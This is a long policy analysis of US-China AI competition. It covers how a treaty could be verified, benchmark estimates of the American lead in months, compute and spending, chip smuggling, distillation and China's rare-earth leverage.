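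Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn military or commercial secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this conflict between transparency and security the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think the conflict would be manageable for superintelligence, because training it would need unusually large sites that countries could keep separate from military AI. That may be optimistic, since the companies closest to superintelligence also build their largest models for ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site complied, though they call the idea speculative.

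Better algorithms would also weaken any limit based on chips. Suppose that training a certain model takes 100,000 chips today and that algorithms improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025. After three years, the same training would take:

100,000 ÷ 4³ ≈ 1,600 chips

The legal limit on computing power would have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build a superintelligence. They put more hope in sharing safety research, which helps even without inspections because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

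### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

Chip controls could help Washington reach an agreement because it could offer to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI. They could also make the agreement easier to check. As long as most advanced chips come from a few companies, inspectors can use sales records and location checks to find out where many of them are. If China made its own advanced chips in large numbers, foreign inspectors would have to rely much more on Beijing's figures.

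Critics think export controls make Beijing less willing to talk. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes them as the defensive half of an American push to reach AGI first. If Chinese officials see the controls that way, they may take an offer to limit AI as another attempt to keep China behind. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which each new restriction leads China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

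The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of this criticism. The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI, according to Bessent. Controls evidently do not prevent modest agreements that require little of either side, but a treaty limiting frontier models would require far more trust.

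There is no evidence yet that relaxing the controls would secure such a treaty. Washington has not publicly offered to relax them in exchange for limits on AI. The H200 would be a weak offer, since Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" from China. Nvidia's Blackwell chips would probably interest Beijing more, but selling them before inspections were working would speed up the Chinese AI development the agreement was meant to limit.

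## How large the American lead is

The further ahead the United States is, the more it could concede to Beijing in a deal, or spend on safety without losing first place. Most detailed estimates from 2026 put the best American models between three and eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American lead is much larger in computing power and smaller in research, and it is unclear whether the United States leads in adoption.

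### From test scores to months

Estimates of the lead in months start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. Epoch AI combines dozens of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. GPT-4, for example, came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months.

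That was the widest gap from 2023 through 2025. The narrowest was four months and the average seven. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was then more than eight months.

A gap measured like this grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears, and then drops suddenly. Estimates therefore tend to understate the American lead if they are made in the week of a big Chinese release, and to overstate it if they are made just before one.

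Another method divides the gap in points by the average speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The two methods can give quite different answers. For Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026. This comes close to comparing the two countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The open models were four months behind on average, and 8 points behind. At the average speed of progress, 8 points take:

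8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Both figures are valid, but they differ because models improve in jumps. A gap counted back to a release date depends on when the last jump came, while the average spreads progress evenly over the year.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

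P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, CAISI can compare models tested on different tasks. It scales its charts so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI then dates a Chinese model by finding the American model closest to it in ability.

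### The estimates of 2026

CAISI judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

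On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which produces what users see on screen. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

People who examined the model more closely were less impressed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess. CAISI and its British counterpart tested only the model's hacking ability and gave no overall figure in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated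 attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at writing an exploit, while the leading models did so in about 20.

In July the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index. Park (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was in fourth place in late October with 55 points, also three behind the best American model. Two days after that article, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, and other American companies released new models in November, so the gap was probably more than three points by December. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

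News reports often give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 15% early in 2026 and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Such percentages are hard to convert into months and can be almost meaningless. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* gives the ratings as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but cut the percentage gap to 1.6%.

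### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3's strengths are uneven, so its rank depends on the test. It led every model in front-end coding, but The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, where some American models solved nearly 90%. When Artificial Analysis revised its index later in the year, Kimi K3's gap behind Fable 5 grew from three points to six, 44 against 50, according to a company post archived on The Code. Neither model had changed, but the new version of the index included 657 private tasks in office automation, among other changes.

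Private tasks matter because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by letting its questions slip into the training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show what this might look like:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Public | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
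| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

Z.ai had rated its model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. That fits the suspicion that the model was tuned to public tests, but the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public. Part of the explanation is that the easier tests no longer separate good models from better ones.

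CAISI is not a neutral party, since it belongs to the department that writes the export controls. But it publishes its methods, and it reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public tests to check that it was running the model properly. It also switches off some of the safeguards that would make American models refuse many hacking tasks. Such safeguards may help explain why a DeepSeek model came second in Artificial Analysis' hacking ranking in October. If Artificial Analysis tested the versions that ordinary customers use, refusals would have lowered the American scores.

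American laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models. Anthropic had Mythos Preview months before the public could use anything as good, and RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, notes that the July rankings left Mythos out. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap in public models at under two months in spring 2026, and at about six months with Mythos included. The larger figure assumes that Chinese companies release their models within weeks of finishing them, which outsiders can't easily check.

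Even a finished and announced model can be hard to classify as available or in-house. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points but was temporarily unavailable. The best model customers could use scored 56, and the best open-weight models scored 44. Available models are the relevant ones for export sales, but for military security and automated research it makes more sense to count the models that laboratories have in-house.

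### What seven months is worth

A gap in months says little about ability unless one knows how fast models are improving. METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. With Epoch AI's average lead of seven months, the ratio between the two countries' best models would be:

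2<sup>7 ÷ 3.6</sup> ≈ 3.9

If the best American model could complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, the best Chinese model could complete tasks that take a person about six.

This assumes that Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, seven months later, and that the doubling time was steady over those months. It also applies a gap from general benchmarks, measured up to 2025, to METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. That is a rough comparison, because a Chinese model can match American ones in one kind of work and be far behind in another, as Kimi K3's results show. A lead of four months would make the ratio about 2.2, and a lead of eight months about 4.7. A model that can do tasks four times as long is also not four times as useful, since many jobs consist of short tasks that both models can do.

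### The trend since 2023

China trails the United States by fewer months than it did in 2023, but most of that narrowing happened by early 2025. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the American lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. The lead then widened again on Epoch AI's measure and has fluctuated since.

| Period | Estimate by | Comparison | Gap in months |
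|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 14 |
| Mid-2025 | Artificial Analysis | Best Chinese and American models | Under 3 |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | Over 8 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
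| July 2026 | Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier | 3 to 5 |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the frontier | At least 4, probably 6 |

The rows are based on different methods, so a difference between one row and the next does not always reflect a real change in the lead. CAISI's two estimates are the easiest to compare, and they suggest that the lead narrowed modestly in the first half of 2026.

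Chinese accounts say the gap has narrowed more sharply. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch AI's data don't support the first figure, since the widest gap they show is 14 months. The second figure is lower than almost every estimate in the table.

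The gap in ability may not have narrowed. METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a 14-month lead meant a fourfold difference in task length, which is almost exactly the difference a seven-month lead makes at the pace of late 2026. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

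### Computing power, spending and electricity

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, based on Epoch AI's figures of 72% and about 10% for their shares. The ratio is only a rough guide to what each country's developers can use. The figure for China leaves out chips that Chinese companies have rented abroad, but some of the capacity inside China is hard to use well. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

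American companies also plan to spend far more than Chinese ones. Amazon told investors in February 2026 to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, though some of it was for warehouses and other non-AI projects. Alibaba announced a year earlier that it would spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's figures in Caixin Global (2026). Private investment figures omit much of what the Chinese state spends, so they overstate the American lead in funding.

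China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't yet make up for its shortage of chips. If China had a tenth of the world's 29.6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity, it would need about 3 gigawatts to run it, less than a thousandth of its generating capacity. Less efficient Chinese chips might double or triple that need but would still barely strain the grid. Abundant power would become an advantage if China could get many more chips, while American companies may run short of power for the chips they have already ordered.

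### Use by the public and by firms

China may well be ahead in public use of AI. Its official internet registry, CNNIC, reported 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. Microsoft estimated US use at 31.3% of working-age adults a few months later. But CNNIC surveys people, while Microsoft infers use from its own product data, and this difference could account for the whole gap.

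Comparisons of firms are even weaker, because China publishes no close equivalent to the US Census Bureau's business survey, which found that a little under a fifth of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025. Beijing has made adoption a priority. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress, contrasts American laboratories' bet on computing power with a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment across the economy. But that strategy doesn't show how many Chinese firms actually use AI, and Ding points out that they were slow to take up cloud computing.

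The best recent data on the use of individual models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In the month to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model there, processing about 85 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. A year earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models were less widely adopted than American ones. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily and care about price, and its figures leave out ChatGPT and everything else that people use directly. The figures show that Chinese models are popular with these developers, but they are very weak evidence of how many firms in either country use AI.

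### Papers and notable models

The American lead in research has shrunk faster than the lead in models. The United States had 31 more of the 100 most-cited AI publications than China in 2021, but only five more in 2024. Its lead in notable models fell from 25 in 2024, when it produced 40 and China produced 15, to 20 in 2025, when it produced 50 and China produced 30.

Some Chinese researchers are less confident than these numbers might suggest. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still needs to catch up in fundamental AI architecture and produce more breakthroughs of its own, since it now tends to improve on existing approaches. Citation counts may not reveal that weakness, because a useful improvement can attract as many citations as an original idea. They also leave out work that companies keep secret. American laboratories publish little about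 how they train their best models, while Chinese developers of open-weight models often release detailed technical reports, so paper counts probably understate the American lead in frontier AI methods.

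## Whether the chip controls slow China

Chinese models trail American ones by several months, and both supporters and critics of the chip controls cite that gap as evidence. The gap doesn't show whether the controls work, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China could buy any chip it wanted. Researchers have to estimate how many chips China goes without, how many it gets despite the rules, and how well its developers manage with fewer.

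### A China that could buy freely

China was already behind the United States when the controls began in October 2022, so they can't explain the whole gap. Free access to chips also doesn't guarantee good models. South Korea could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet it produced five notable models in 2025, while China produced 30.

The timing of changes in the American lead is also weak evidence of whether the controls work. The lead shrank to under three months by mid-2025, although BIS had tightened the rules in October 2023, and then grew again after the ban on the H20. Supporters of the controls can explain this by arguing that Chinese companies spent 2024 using chips they had bought earlier and ran short in 2025, but critics can reply that the estimates of the lead use different methods and shift with release dates.

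Chip numbers give a firmer answer. In late 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations covered by that October's rules had usually brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce as much AI compute in 2026 as 23 million H100s. If a fifth of that went to China, it would receive:

23 million × 0.2 = 4.6 million H100 equivalents

That is more than five times the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The calculation is crude. Beijing might have limited purchases from Nvidia even without American controls, and while chips are scarce, many of those 4.6 million would have been diverted from American customers. But only a very large error would reverse the conclusion that the controls leave China with much less compute than it would otherwise have.

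### Chinese developers on their shortage

Chinese developers have complained for years about their access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to the next generation of research, while his team used most of its compute to serve existing customers. He estimated a 20% chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

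Complaints like these are weak evidence by themselves. A developer that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment, and American executives complain about shortages too. In February 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had run out of chips and could not offer a new model to all its paying customers.

Two more specific admissions are stronger evidence. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. A month earlier, Tencent, which had the money to buy more compute, told investors that it would spend less on equipment in 2025 than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips.

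The clearest case of a delay is DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to its R1 model. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Huawei's software was too immature to keep them running. Huawei did report in 2025 that it had trained a large model of its own, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, but few developers have followed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which the hardware was known had used Chinese chips.

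Black-market prices also suggest that buyers in China can't easily replace Nvidia's chips, since they are willing to pay so much and take the risk. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that the price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million on China's black market.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in the number of chips it makes, but each of its chips does far less:

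| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's number as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 25% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | – | Under 4% |

These are Epoch AI's median estimates, and outside estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Huawei's use of stockpiled foreign parts may explain part of the gap. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 2025 total therefore overstates what China could make alone.

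Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with an older type of machine. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that advantage through 2030.

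Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model, the share that work, known as the yield, is:

Yield = e<sup>−A × D</sup>

Here A is the area in square centimetres and D is the number of flaws per square centimetre. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that Huawei's yield had risen to nearly 40%. Each processor in the 910C measured about 6.65 square centimetres, which gives a D of about 0.14. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the processors to about 4 square centimetres. With the same rate of flaws, the yield would rise to:

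e<sup>−4 × 0.14</sup> ≈ 57%

Huawei would get more working chips from each silicon wafer, but each chip would have less room for circuits. Huawei's 950 chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

SMIC's capacity is not the tightest limit on Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all of that capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processors a year.

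Memory is scarcer. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

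Other Chinese designers need the same factories and memory as Huawei. Cambricon hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC would have to fit them in alongside orders from several other important customers. Cambricon's production may therefore reduce the number of chips Huawei can make.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

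All the public estimates of smuggling are large and very uncertain:

| Estimate by | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

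Epoch AI's median would be about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same CNAS work, so the agreement between the first three rows is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many AI chips have been diverted to China. The first counts the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second counts sellers inside China and multiplies their number by how much each seems to sell. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively.

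The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two companies account for almost nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100 equivalents. They charged one of the company's co-founders in March 2026. In the indictment, prosecutors state that $510 million worth reached China and suggest that most of the rest did too. Courts have not yet tested most of the large allegations. One case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s.

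Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, but this part is disputed. The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them, leaving 50,000 missing. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Nvidia hasn't said how many it found there, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

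Suppose that Megaspeed smuggled nothing and all the other allegations are true. About 171,000 H100 equivalents remain, and the total depends on what share of smuggling comes to light:

If 80% comes to light: 171,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 214,000

If 25% does: 171,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 684,000

If 10% does: 171,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 1.7 million

Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible. It uses 25% as its middle value, partly because authorities detect roughly that share of tax evasion. The estimate therefore depends more on the comparison with tax evasion than on whether Megaspeed is guilty.

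Trade statistics offer a separate check. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and as an import from Taiwan in China's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, finds that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

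That ratio proves little, because lawful shipments through a third country create the same mismatch, and the customs category includes ordinary servers without AI chips. Prices are stronger evidence, since the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian data cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it might be H200s that Washington had licensed, since customs records don't show which chips the servers contain. In a narrower comparison, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

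SemiAnalysis gets its figure of 1.5 gigawatts from a model of chip shipments that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check it. In H100s, at the ratio for the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025 (29.6 gigawatts for 17.1 million), it comes to:

1.5 ÷ 29.6 × 17.1 million ≈ 870,000 H100 equivalents

This is close to Epoch AI's median and well inside its range. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power used by the chips, and not by cooling and other equipment, the figure would be more than twice as high.

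In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. In December 2026 he admitted that they were, which ended any serious argument about whether it happens. But he didn't tell the senators how many chips are smuggled, which McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the most important thing they needed to learn. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Huang told them Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof that Megaspeed had. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the hearings revealed "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia whatever the company knew. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

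BIS has had little money to catch smugglers. CNAS estimated that the profits from just three reported cases came to $140 million, while the bureau's yearly budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

Smuggling has weakened the controls but has not cancelled them out. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers supplied China with the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips in 2025 alone. The world's stock of AI compute grew by about 10.2 million H100 equivalents that year. If China had bought a fifth of that in an open market, it would have gained about 2 million. On these rough figures, smugglers supplied perhaps a quarter of what China might have bought without the controls.

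### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of the compute available to China. The share is hard to check because the companies that rent out chips rarely name their customers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total in two ways. One analyst added up legal shipments, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen that figure estimated how much compute China's AI services and laboratories would need, and got 2.8 million. The second analyst warned that the demand-side estimate involved a lot of guesswork and that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

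Some people who favour controls would rather let China rent chips than buy them. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, argue that American firms earn the profits, that Washington can watch what Chinese laboratories do and cut them off almost instantly, and that renting makes Chinese companies slightly less eager to use domestic chips. The November rule shows that Washington can cut them off, but its ability to watch them is more doubtful, given how hard it has been to establish who was using Megaspeed's machines. A Chinese company also keeps any model it has trained on rented chips after the rental ends.

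Supply was already tightening before the rule. Downing reported that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business.

### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek used good engineering to get more out of a limited supply of chips when it built its V3 model. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token it processes. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and wrote its own software to keep the slow connections between its H800 chips from delaying the computation.

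The chip shortage probably encouraged some of these efficiency gains. But efficiency is a poor long-term substitute for chips, because rivals can use the same techniques on more chips. A technique that halves the cost of training for everyone doesn't change how much one country can train relative to the other. DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues list several pieces of its software among the Chinese innovations that have spread around the world.

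### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can narrow the gap between the two without any new technique. American laboratories forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These allegations come from competitors, and only the American laboratories have the account records that would confirm them.

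Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. Suppose that each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of text:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace a model's initial training, which has traditionally used most of the chips. It could still matter a great deal later, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to turn much smaller models into strong reasoners.

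Distillation makes it harder to judge the controls by comparing models. A Chinese model six months behind American ones might have got that close through Chinese research, smuggled chips or, in part, copying an American model. If copying is important, Chinese developers would find it much harder to overtake the American laboratories than to follow closely behind them.

### What the controls cost American firms

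Matteo Crosignani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and three co-authors measured the cost of export controls to American suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). They noted when Washington put each Chinese company under the controls and used supply records to identify its American suppliers. They then compared those suppliers with similar firms that had no such customers.

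The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that Washington had not targeted, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

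This is good evidence that export controls have a domestic cost. It is weaker evidence about the controls on AI chips, because the study covers many kinds of technology, mostly in ordinary market conditions, while AI chips are in short supply and Nvidia can easily find other buyers. Also, a fall in share prices is a loss to shareholders, which is not the same as a loss to the whole economy.

Economists know less about how restrictions affect Chinese innovation. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patent citations to measure how far American and Chinese technology had drawn apart in each field. In fields where the two had drawn apart, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. China seems to have put effort into reinventing what it used to buy. But most of the data predate the 2022 chip controls,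 and the study shows a correlation, so something else may have caused both the separation and the patents.

### China's answer in rare earths

China can also use export controls against the United States. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory equipment. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which go into some chips.

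China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium are the ones most clearly linked to American chip policy. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. The direct cost was probably modest. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on the two would lower American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

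Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven of them and for the magnets that contain them, in response to President Trump's tariffs rather than to chip controls. Within weeks, Ford stopped making one of its models in Chicago for lack of magnets. When Washington allowed H20 sales again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets.

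The dispute returned in late September, when BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. Ten days later Beijing announced far wider rare-earth controls, some covering goods made outside China. The two governments suspended both measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. A full account of the chip controls therefore has to include the concessions Washington makes to keep importing rare-earth magnets, which studies of supplier losses would not measure.

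Using such leverage also has drawbacks for China. Laura Alfaro and three co-authors studied the aftermath of an earlier round of Chinese rare-earth restrictions, around 2010, and found that innovation and exports surged outside China in the industries that relied on the metals most. That supports the warning from critics of American chip controls that a customer who is cut off learns to manage without the supplier.

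### How long the shortage could last

Supporters of the controls say that they take time to have an effect, and some evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000. Those Nvidia chips, mostly models designed to fall below the limits, still work. China's stock of foreign memory also delayed the effect of the 2024 restrictions by about two years. The controls of 2022 to 2025 were therefore a weak test of what a real shortage would do.

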